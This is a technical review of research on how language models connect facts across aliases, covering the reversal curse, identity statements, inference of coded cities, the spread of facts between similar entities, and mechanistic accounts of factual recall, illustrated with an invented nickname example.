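The nuclear norm $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along each of its independent directions. Roughly, a matrix has a small nuclear norm if it is built from a few shared patterns.

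The two theorems hold for at least two pairs of names and assume that this problem has a single best solution. In the first, the model trains only on the forward facts, and the solution $W^+$ satisfies

$$h_{[b,r_-],a'}(W^+) = 0 \quad \text{for every wrong first name } a'.$$

When asked for Kestrel's real name, the model gives Mara Velling exactly the same score as every other person's real name. Berglund and colleagues measured the same pattern in GPT-3, which gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

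In the second theorem, the training data also contains identity statements for all the names. The solution $W^*$ then satisfies

$$h_{[b,r_-],s'}(W^*) > 0 \quad \text{for every wrong answer } s',$$

so the model gives the right name the highest score, although it has never seen a reversed fact.

A calculation with the two-by-two matrix below shows where the difference comes from. The columns represent reading "Mara Velling" and reading "Kestrel", in that order. The rows show how much reading each name favours "Mara Velling" and "Kestrel" as outputs, compared with the corresponding names of other people.

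$$\begin{pmatrix} f & g \\ l & m \end{pmatrix}$$

The link statement requires $l$ to be at least 1, and the number needed for the reverse question is $g$. The sum of the two singular values is

$$\sqrt{f^2+g^2+l^2+m^2+2\,|fm-gl|}.$$

With the link statement alone, $f$ and $m$ can be zero. If $l = 1$, the sum is then $1 + |g|$, which is smallest when $g$ is zero. The model therefore doesn't learn the reverse direction, because doing so would only increase the norm.

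Identity statements also require $f$ and $m$ to be at least 1. If all three numbers are 1, the sum is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, when $g = 0$, but only 2 when $g = 1$, so filling in the missing direction now makes the norm smaller. With four ones, the two columns are the same, so reading either name has the same effect and one shared pattern is enough for both. The full proof handles further terms and shows only that $g$ is positive, but this is the main reason it is.

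When Ma and colleagues trained this model on ten pairs, the weights matched the theory in both cases.

### Half the answers right, and a shortcut

In the pretrained Llama model, the same idea raised accuracy on the reversed questions from about zero to about 50%, both for married couples and for parents and children, without changing the model or the training method. But the plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work at all. Ma and colleagues had to reword it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which mentions the reverse relation. Repeating each forward fact six times also helped considerably.

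For Mara Velling, the training text might therefore look like this:

- Mara Velling's nickname is Kestrel. (six times)
- The real name of the person with Mara Velling's nickname is Mara Velling.
- The name of Kestrel is Kestrel.

The reworded sentence requires the model to predict "Mara Velling", which Coda-Forno and colleagues find necessary. The plain form also requires this, so predicting the name is evidently not sufficient.

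Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rewording also teaches a shortcut. In "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the answer is a name that already appears in the question, so the model can learn to copy it. It then answers "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. Within a few training steps, the model was copying the name almost every time. The share of copied answers then fell to around 10% before slowly growing again. They consider the shortcut hard to remove and attribute the gap between 50% and 100% to it.

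Aliases could make this worse. A man's own name is not a sensible answer to a question about who his wife is, but "Kestrel" is a fairly natural answer to a question about Kestrel's name, and the third training sentence even teaches it. No one seems to have tested whether a model can distinguish the two kinds of name.

Accuracy also fell with name length, from nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers to about 10% when they were three-token names such as Catalina. "Mara Velling" probably has at least three tokens. The result also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training and tends to keep the nuclear norm small. Accuracy was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The theory predicts some dependence on this setting, but this sensitivity means the method needs careful tuning.

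For a developer with a list of nicknames, writing each link in both orders is simpler and more reliable than adding identity statements. Those statements would be more useful in pretraining, where nobody knows which links are missing. However, Ma and colleagues kept all the sentences about a couple in the same training batch, and ordinary pretraining text would not be grouped that way.

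## Can a model connect two names when no text says they are the same?

A model can sometimes infer that a new name refers to something it already knows. The best evidence comes from fine-tuning models on text that identifies famous cities only by code numbers. But models also extend facts from one name to another merely because the two have something in common, and this is hard to distinguish from recognising that both names refer to the same entity.

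### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about each coded city's distance and direction from a known city. For example, City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago.

For each code they used 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not simply learn the names of neighbouring places. They also changed every distance by a random amount of up to 200 km and rounded it, so it would not match a figure the model had memorised in pretraining. This gave 5,045 training examples per code, and the model saw each once.

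The model has to combine clues from separate training examples, because no single example identifies the city. One exact distance narrows the location to a circle, a second to at most two points, and a third is usually enough to determine which point is correct.

When Treutlein and colleagues asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs. Picking one of the five cities at random would have scored 20%. The fine-tuned model was also consistently above the baseline at choosing the right city from five options when the other four were in the same country, such as Lyon and Marseille for Paris, and at choosing the right country when the others were nearby. Treutlein and colleagues give these scores only in plots.

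The model also had to choose a common food in the coded city from five options. When the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 overall, and its typical error on distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5.

This is alias transfer with an inferred link. "City 50337" is an alias for Paris, and the model learned about French food in pretraining, under names such as "Paris" and "France". No training text identified City 50337 as Paris or mentioned what people eat there, so the model must have used the distances to connect the code to what it had learned about Paris or France. The food question is weaker evidence than the name question because a model can answer it by identifying only the country.

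Every prompt also helped the model by stating that the code numbers were ones a GPS company had given to real cities. The equivalent for Kestrel would be to tell the model that Kestrel is the code name of a real glaciologist, then train it on thousands of clues that fit only Mara Velling. Ordinary text rarely contains such a statement or so many clues.

GPT-3.5 did worse with the clues in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. With up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, it did no better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works out the city during training, since it seems unable to do so while answering. The reverse is true of two-step questions, where models do better with the facts in the prompt.

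### Where the inference fails

Treutlein and colleagues chose the five cities because they are all famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models mistook it for Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

Imprecise distances can't fully explain this. The model could tell London from Paris, which are about 350 km apart, as are Ankara and Istanbul. Treutlein and colleagues blame a bias from pretraining towards well-known cities. The model seems to pick a famous city that fits the clues reasonably well, which is often not the best fit. If it has the same bias with people, it might mistake a little-known glaciologist called Kestrel for a more famous colleague.

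The result also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, training small additions to the model's weights. With additions in every layer, the model almost completely failed to answer questions about the hidden cities. With an addition in a single middle layer, it partly succeeded for Tokyo, probably because it had less capacity to memorise the training examples.

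In the same study, adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations at the code worked at least as well as fine-tuning. The suggested explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, and training only has to steer the code towards it. If so, the method works only for entities the model already knows. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical terms. Fine-tuning sometimes led a model to answer correctly about terms it had not trained on, but hardly ever without some earlier trace of the fact. The locations experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when Kestrel and Mara Velling are both new to the model.

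### When one shared fact brings a second

Huang and colleagues study a simpler process that can look the same from outside. Suppose the training text contains these three sentences about an invented institute:

- Mara Velling works at the Fjell Institute.
- Mara Velling was born in Bodø.
- Kestrel works at the Fjell Institute.

The training text also contains similar sentences about other institutes, whose staff were born elsewhere. Asked where Kestrel was born, a model may answer "Bodø", because the only person at that institute whose birthplace is in the training text was born there. This answer is right if Kestrel is Mara Velling and wrong if Kestrel is a colleague from Bergen. The model gives the same answer in both cases because the training text is identical.

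To test this, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on 100 invented people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a first fact, such as being born in Brazil. The training data also included a second fact, such as writing code in Assembly, for four people in each group. The researchers then asked the models for the second fact about the other 16.

The score is the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model gave it the highest probability. A model that ranked the five programming languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 2.

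| Shared fact and second fact | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Country of birth and programming language | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Profession and disliked colour | 1.64 | 1.84 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
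| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.63 |

The first row is the easiest to explain, because the models had already learned in pretraining that people in Paris speak French. The other rows pair unrelated facts, and most models still extended the second fact to new people with only four examples per group.

The averages make the evidence look more uniform than it is. Qwen did worse than guessing on two of the pairings, and 1.84 is barely better than guessing. Huang and colleagues also tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the best test result, which makes all the scores look somewhat better. Sport and music is the most convincing of the arbitrary pairings, since all five models did clearly better than guessing.

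A further test used 500 real people and paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random. Random guessing would give the correct sport an average rank of 4.5. The average rank was 0.68 for Gemma, 1.41 for OLMo, 1.36 for Mistral and 3.30 for Qwen, while Llama's runs varied too much to interpret. So a model can learn to infer someone's sport from their birthplace even when the person has a real name.

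The models may connect the two facts without regard to whom they describe. *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (Peng, An and colleagues, 2025) finds that one linear transformation can turn a model's scores for "X lives in the city of" into its scores for "X lives in the country of", whoever X is. This helps when the facts go together, as living in Paris and living in France do, but produces false answers when they don't.

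### Why two matrices generalise and one does not

Huang and colleagues explain the effect using a model with a single attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The layer's value matrix determines what the model takes from a token such as "Kestrel", and its output matrix turns this into scores for possible answers. Only the product of the two matrices affects the answer, so theorists often replace them with one combined matrix.

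Both versions can represent the same answers, but training leads them to different solutions. Huang and colleagues trained both on facts about 80 people in 20 groups of four, giving the second fact for only one person per group. Both learned the training data perfectly. The version with separate matrices also gave the right second fact for the other three people in each group, while the combined version did no better than chance.

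With a combined matrix, training favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. No training sentence mentions Kestrel's birthplace, so preferring one town would increase that sum without improving the fit. The model therefore gives every town the same score. With separate matrices, training favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, as in the theory of identity statements. This norm is smaller when the model treats Kestrel like Mara Velling than when it treats her as a special case. Ma and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, reversing a link with the help of identity statements is the same mathematical problem.

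The theory also gives a minimum for the margin, the lead of the expected answer over any other. Let $m_{\text{train}}$ be the number of people in each group for whom the model learns both facts, and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number for whom it learns only the first. With separate matrices,

$$\text{margin} \ge \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

On this scale, every fact in the training data has a margin of at least 1. If Mara Velling and Kestrel are the only two names at the institute, both numbers and the minimum are 1. Bodø then has a margin of at least 1 as Kestrel's birthplace, the same minimum that training set for Mara Velling's. With 100 colleagues instead of one, the minimum falls to 0.1, but Bodø still ranks first for every colleague.

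### One person's facts given to another

This process is useful when the two names belong to one person but harmful when they don't. Suppose the second fact is that Mara Velling faked her ice-core data. A model that has learned to associate the accusation with her institute could repeat it about an innocent colleague, even if no training text accused that colleague. By the calculation above, the model's confidence in the false answer could be just as high as in a true one.

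The Ankara result is a milder case that researchers have observed. The model mistook one city for a similar one, so it would presumably have answered further questions about the code with facts about Istanbul. When the entities are people, similarly spelled names may add to the risk of confusing them.

It is unclear how often this happens with ordinary training text. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, everyone who shared the first fact also shared the second. A real institute employs people from many towns, so a model trained on text about them would learn that the employer does not determine the birthplace. The risk is probably highest for a small group that rarely appears in the training text, because the model may have seen details about only one member.

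### Recognising a person or generalising from similar people

*Out-of-Context Abduction* classes the locations result as induction, which means finding a pattern common to many observations. A model can guess what Kestrel is like from such a pattern, but to establish who she is, it needs facts that fit only one person. A statement that she led the 2025 expedition would identify her, because the expedition had one leader, but one that she took part in it would not.

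An experiment could use this difference by training a model on text that separately describes Kestrel and Mara Velling as the leader of the same expedition. The text would also describe a colleague, Ola Brekke, who shares just as many facts with Velling but none that identifies her. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | The model has recognised one person | The model generalises from similar people |
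|---|---|---|
| Ask about Kestrel for a detail on which colleagues differ | Gives Velling's detail | Does little better than guessing |
| Ask for the same detail about Brekke | Does not give Velling's detail | Gives it about as often as for Kestrel |
| Add a text that places Kestrel and Velling on different continents on the same day | Stops giving Kestrel any of Velling's facts | Hardly changes its answers |
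| Ask for Kestrel's real name | Names Velling | May name any of the colleagues |

For the first test, the training text must give the detail for several colleagues, with different values. Otherwise the model could extend Velling's detail to everyone at the institute from a single example. The last test would not be enough on its own, since the model might name Velling only because she is the best-known glaciologist who roughly fits.

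Like other alias tests, the experiment would also need control nicknames, in this case nicknames that share nothing with Velling. They should appear in the same kinds of question, because *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) finds that models invent answers about unknown subjects more often for some relations than for others. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a similar control, with 16,000 people whom the model never saw in training.

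A brief search in October 2026 found no study that makes this comparison, but it was not thorough enough to rule one out. Huang and colleagues do not ask whether two names belong to one person. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* measures how well five models internally group mentions of the same entity and separate mentions of different ones, with scores from 0.66 to 0.9. It does not test whether the models can infer a new link from scattered facts.

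The locations experiment comes closest, because the model had to choose Paris over other French cities that fit the distances almost as well. But Paris is also the most famous of those cities, which may explain the choice. Researchers could make the test stricter by giving Paris two codes and a nearby city a third, training the model on an invented fact about one of the Paris codes, and then asking about the other two codes. If the model gave the fact for the second Paris code but not for the nearby city's code, that would be good evidence that it recognised the two Paris codes as one place.

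## How does a model get from a name to a fact, and where can two names meet?

To say where Kestrel works, a model has to get from the word "Kestrel" to "Tromsø" within a few dozen layers. If it learned the fact under "Mara Velling", it may either represent the two names so similarly that one lookup works for both, or first retrieve "Mara Velling" from "Kestrel" and then look up her workplace. Researchers have measured parts of both processes, but mostly in experiments that were not about aliases.

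### From a name to an answer

Each layer of a language model has attention, which passes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The layer's output at each token is a list of numbers called a hidden state.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives an early account of how a model recalls a fact. The study tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

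The early layers first combine the name's tokens at its last token, the only one that can draw on all the others. MLPs in these layers then add facts and associations. To see these, Geva and colleagues listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens for the hidden state at each layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

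Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention in the later layers then uses it to pick out the right fact from the hidden state at the name. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the name in these layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Attention is selecting one fact from many here, because before this step the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the name's hidden state promoted.

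For Mara Velling, the model would combine the parts of her name at the name's last token, add associations such as glaciers, Norway and Tromsø, and select Tromsø because the question asks which city she works in.

Later work has corrected parts of this account. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention to recall facts. Models also learn these steps in a different order from the one in which they use them. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining several small models on invented biographies. The middle and later layers learned to extract the facts first, and the lower layers added more information to the names only afterwards.

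The account also covers only questions that the models answered correctly. A model can memorise a text without being able to use its facts this way. In *Physics of Language Models*, for example, a model that had memorised invented biographies could not answer questions about people who had not appeared in its practice questions.

### Two ways to reach the same fact

In this account, everything the model recalls about a person depends on the hidden state at the end of the name. If "Kestrel" and "Mara Velling" lead to nearly the same hidden state early on, they have a shared representation, and the later layers will process them alike. The model then needs only one lookup for both names, so a fact learned under either name carries over to the other.

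Otherwise, the model can use two-step recall. "Kestrel" produces its own hidden state, from which the model retrieves "Mara Velling" much as it would retrieve an employer or a birthplace. The model then has to look up her workplace in the remaining layers.

| | Shared representation | Two-step recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state after "Kestrel" | Close to the one after "Mara Velling" | Different, but leads to "Mara Velling" |
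| Lookups needed | One | Two |
| Fact learned under "Kestrel", question about Mara Velling | Works equally well | Requires a link from "Mara Velling" to "Kestrel" |
| Likely failure | The model confuses similar names | The second lookup comes too late |

The two ways can overlap. If the model identifies "Kestrel" as Mara Velling by layer 5, its hidden state for "Kestrel" may resemble the one for "Mara Velling" from then on, and every fact stored in later layers is still available. If it identifies her only in layer 25 of 32, it has few layers left to find the fact.

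In RedirectQA, mentions of an entity under one name helped with questions about it under another, which fits both explanations. Shi's experiment is more informative, because accuracy rose considerably once an indirect description produced nearly the same hidden state as the real name. This suggests that a shared representation helps facts carry over, at least for entities the model already knows.

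### What training on one name does to another

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) shows why training on one name can change what the model represents for another. The explanation concerns the last MLP in the layers that recognise names. A name activates the MLP's internal units to different degrees, and each unit adds its own fixed list of numbers to the output.

Let $\alpha_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ for "Mara Velling", $\beta_i$ its activation for "Kestrel", and $v_i$ the list of numbers that the unit adds. The representations of the two names are

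$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad b = \sum_i \beta_i v_i.$$

Training can't change $a$ directly. It changes the lists $v_i$, which the two names share. If $L$ is the training loss and $\eta$ the step size, one step of gradient descent changes the representations by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert\alpha\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b},$$

$$\Delta b = -\eta \lVert\beta\rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} - \eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

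The first term in each line is the change due to the name's own training examples. The second is the change due to examples about the other name, and its size depends on the overlap $\alpha\cdot\beta$.

Suppose there are only three units, with activations (1, 1, 0) for "Mara Velling" and (1, 0, 1) for "Kestrel". The model trains on the sentence "Mara Velling works in Tromsø", which doesn't mention Kestrel, so $\partial L/\partial b$ is zero. Since $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ and $\alpha\cdot\beta = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1$, the changes are

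$$\Delta a = -2\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

The representation of "Kestrel" therefore moves in the same direction as that of "Mara Velling", but half as far. It would move equally far if both names activated exactly the same units, and not at all if they shared no active units.

The model outputs "Tromsø" as soon as that city scores higher than every other, so half the movement does not mean that half the facts carry over. A small movement may be enough if the model associates nothing else with Kestrel's workplace, while a large one may fail if the model strongly associates "Kestrel" with birds.

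The equations don't depend on whether two names belong to the same person. Suppose the name of an unrelated person, Mara Lunde, produces the activations (1, 0, 1) because the first unit responds to "Mara". Training on Mara Velling's workplace then moves Mara Lunde's representation by the same amount as it moved Kestrel's in the example, and the model may start placing her in Tromsø too.

Mara Velling's nickname, "Kestrel", looks nothing like her full name. Before the model learns the link, its representation of "Mara Velling" therefore probably overlaps less with "Kestrel" than with "Mara Lunde", the name of a different person. Training on the link would have to increase the overlap between one person's two names without also increasing it between the names of different people.

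The calculation covers one layer, holds the activations fixed, and leaves out the connection that carries each token's state past the MLP. In a real model, training also changes the earlier layers, and the effects accumulate over many layers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured gradient alignment, which captures a related effect across a whole model.

### Names that sound like places

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, observed this kind of interference in fine-tuning. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

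The model perfectly learned new facts about both word-like names and random identifiers, but learning the word-like names made it lose more of what it already knew. After it learned a million facts with word-like names, its accuracy on previously known facts fell by 39 percentage points. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may wrongly place Milan there too. With random identifiers, the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points however many facts the model learned.

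Kaplan and colleagues also tested intermediate names, which they made by replacing one or two pieces of each word-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of each kind of name were to its representations of real city names. They then fine-tuned on 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
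|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Word-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Word-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Word-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more an invented name resembled real city names inside the model, the more it interfered with them. With a million facts, the drop was 38 to 41 points for word-like place names and 4 points for random ones, whether the answers were real country names, invented country names or random labels.

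The hidden states of real entities in a middle layer also changed more when the model learned word-like names than when it learned random identifiers. They drifted by about 11% with word-like names and 5% with random identifiers, by Kaplan and colleagues' measure based on cosine similarity. Most of the 5% drift happened early, while the model was learning the format of the questions.

Their explanation has the same form as Wang and Sun's equations. Let $k_j$ be the model's representation of a new name, $k_h$ that of an existing one, $u_y$ the output direction for an answer $y$, $u_{a_j}$ the direction for the new fact's answer, and $\bar u_j$ the average of the output directions, weighted by the model's predictions. Training on the new fact changes the score of answer $y$ for the existing name by approximately

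$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{a_j}-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle.$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two names. This overlap is large for Milan and Bergadena, so a push towards Greece for one also affects the other.

Over many new facts, the total interference depends on the sum of the squared overlaps. For example, 10,000 facts with an overlap of 0.1 each give a sum of 100, as do a million facts with an overlap of 0.01 each. The model forgets a fact more readily if this sum is large and the right answer initially had only a small lead. Kaplan and colleagues treat this as a rough approximation that predicts which names interfere more, but not exactly how much more.

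They measured damage to existing facts, not alias transfer. Still, if the same overlap drives both, making a model share more between names also risks more confusion. In a related experiment, Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 by penalising changes to the model's output probabilities. They did not test whether the penalty would also weaken useful transfer between two names of one person.

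The results also help interpret Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, which used random strings as aliases. A string such as "xyz" shares little with "Cleopatra", so similar spelling is unlikely to explain why their model used older facts about Cleopatra. The model must have learned the connection from the link statement, but the experiment does not show whether it used a shared representation or two lookups.

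### When every entity has its own symbol

Wang and Sun tested whether the reversal curse would persist if models did not have to recognise entities by name. They trained ordinary transformers, the type of network behind most language models, giving each entity its own symbol and its own adjustable list of numbers. The training data included some facts in both directions and others in only one, and the models then had to give the missing direction.

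They succeeded, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.810 and 0.975 for models with 1 to 18 layers and training sets of different sizes. This score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked it first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. Wang and Sun report the best test result from each training run, which raises the scores somewhat. Even so, the result contrasts with the earlier experiments, in which seeing some facts in both directions did not help models reverse others.

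When Wang and Sun gave the entities names, ordinary models scored 0.0% regardless of depth. Each name had two tokens, like a first and a last name, and each token appeared in the names of ten entities. Wang and Sun suggest that the models failed because of this overlap and because a model may represent an entity differently when it reads the entity's name than when it is about to produce it.

To address the second problem, they built a model that predicts the next entity's internal representation instead of its name. The same early layers produce this representation and process names in the input, so an entity has the same representation as an input and as a prediction target. The smallest version scored 0.864, averaged over three runs. The largest, with 21 layers, scored 0.230, which fits their prediction that interference from overlapping names accumulates with depth.

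They then varied how many entities shared each first or last name. More sharing consistently lowered the scores, and just 20 entities per name were enough to bring deeper models' scores close to zero. They ran this test only on the new design, since ordinary models already failed completely. Making the model wider helped slightly.

A memory layer that gives each distinct name almost its own storage slot helped much more. But Wang and Sun warn that it would make learning harder when two names mean the same thing. The layer would stop Mara Velling and Mara Lunde from interfering with each other, but it would also remove the overlap through which a fact about Mara Velling could spread to Kestrel. Ordinary models still failed with the memory layer, so separating the names is not enough by itself.

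In another test, the new design had to connect a new name with a value that no training sentence gave directly. It had to learn that Z equals 8 from "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.718, while ordinary models failed. This is perhaps the closest of Wang and Sun's tests to learning about Kestrel through a link statement. But every entity in their experiments had only one name, so they did not test alias transfer.

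### Do two names of one entity look alike inside a model?

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* compares the hidden states of different names in real sentences. When entities had several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 for grouping them correctly, where 1 would mean perfect separation. Methods based only on the words scored well below this.

In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8, then fell in later layers. The model therefore seems to bring different names together fairly early, around the point where, according to Geva and colleagues, it adds facts to a name.

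All the models scored noticeably lower on entities with very different names. The study measures how different two names are by the share of characters that would have to change to turn one into the other. By this measure, "Kestrel" and "Mara Velling" differ by about 0.83. The scores dropped for entities whose names differed by more than 0.8 on average, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, on which Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5.

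Llama-2 7B's answers followed a similar pattern when it completed prompts that used different names for the same organisation and asked when it was founded or where it had its headquarters. When an organisation's names were similar, an average of 71% of completions matched the most common one, compared with 39% when the names were very different. This fits the idea that facts carry over more easily between names with similar hidden states. But each group contained only 20 organisations, and the figures measure agreement, so a model could score well by repeating the same wrong answer.

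There are two reasons to be cautious about the hidden-state scores. The model read each sentence twice, and the measurement used the second mention. A sentence about a Basque basketball club might therefore identify the team even if "Taugrés" alone would not. The analysis also reduced each hidden state to 20 numbers with a method designed to separate labelled groups. Two names could be close in those 20 numbers but far apart in the thousands of other dimensions, and those differences may also affect how training on one name changes the other.

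These measurements show that models often represent familiar names of one entity similarly when the names appear in context. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* provides further evidence of this by describing a single unit for several forms of "FBI". The measurements don't show that the similarity causes facts to carry over, or that a few hundred fine-tuning sentences can create it for a new nickname. However, the experiment with hidden cities suggests that fine-tuning can move a new code towards an existing representation.

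### Why the second lookup can come too late

If the two names do not share a representation, the model has to find Mara Velling first and then her workplace. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) shows how the second step can fail even when the first succeeds.

The researchers trained an eight-layer network from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities, each with 20 relations to others. The network saw every fact on its own. It also saw many two-step combinations of 95% of the facts, but none that included the other 5%. In our example, it might learn "Kestrel is Mara Velling" and "Mara Velling works in Tromsø" separately, and also see sentences about other people that give a workplace directly after a nickname.

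The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new combinations of the practised facts. With around 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. But it never learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, even after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues then replaced hidden states inside the network with those from a slightly different question to see which ones affected the answer. They also converted hidden states into rankings of entities and looked at the top ones. The lower layers looked up the first fact, and by layer 5 the network had found the entity linking the two facts. The upper layers looked up the second fact.

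The network therefore needs the second fact in its upper layers. The lower layers already contain every fact, because the network also has to answer single questions, but the lookup has moved past those layers by the time the second fact is needed. For combinations that appear in training, storing another copy of the second fact in the upper layers takes less storage than memorising each combination separately, so training favours the copy. Training does not favour a second copy of facts that appear only on their own.

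Even in the combinations that failed, layer 5 contained the correct intermediate entity. So a network could identify Mara Velling from "Kestrel" and still be unable to retrieve Tromsø, because her workplace is stored only in layers the computation has already passed.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age, and the results support this explanation. These networks did learn to use facts they had seen only in isolation. They could look up both ages side by side in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact was enough. A version that reused the same weights in different layers also got better at the two-step task.

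According to *Before the Word* (2026), Biran and colleagues (2024) similarly found that existing language models identify the middle entity in early layers and look up the second fact in late ones. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This gives the model more layers for the second lookup, so many of those failures probably happened because too few layers were left, not because the model lacked the facts.

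But the position of the facts cannot be the only problem, since accuracy stayed near chance even when Balesni and colleagues trained the two facts into suitable layers. Wang and Sun's explanation may account for this. The model stores the city under the hidden state it has after reading "Hay", but retrieving Hay from "Russ" may produce a different hidden state, under which the model doesn't find the city. Identity statements could help connect the two hidden states.

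A model can also recall a fact without being able to use it for anything else. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which the model can only recall. Recall predicted a fact's usefulness less well than how easily a simple linear rule could read the fact from the model before fine-tuning. These inferences were about statistical regularities, not about whether two people are the same, but the result is another reason not to expect a model to give a fact under a nickname just because it can give it under the usual name.

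A researcher could find out which process a model uses for a new nickname by fine-tuning the model on the link and comparing the hidden states after "Kestrel" and "Mara Velling" in the same neutral sentence, before and after training. Nicknames without a link and strangers with similar names would serve as controls. If the two states became much more alike in the early layers, the model would probably be using a shared representation. If they remained different but "Mara Velling" appeared in a later layer, the researcher could copy the state from that layer back into an earlier layer. If the model then answered "Tromsø", it had originally identified the right person, but in too late a layer to look up where she works.

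## What training text makes a fact retrievable under several names?

A language model retrieves a fact about a person much more easily when the training text states it close to the person's name, in several wordings and sentence orders. The evidence for this is strong when the question uses the same name as the training text, but thin when it uses another name, and most advice about what to write for that second case is inference.

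### 100,000 invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran the main experiment in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on small models trained on controlled data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, and a program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the others use a pronoun.

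They pretrained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on only these biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. So the model had trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on any questions about them. Only exact matches counted as correct.

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
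| One per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One per person, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One set of sentences per person, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings per person, fixed sentence order | 41% |
| Five wordings per person, each shuffled | 96.6% |

In the first row, the model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each attribute. It still failed on nearly every question except those about birth dates, which were always the first attribute after the name, and on those it scored 33%. A model with 682 million weights, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better.

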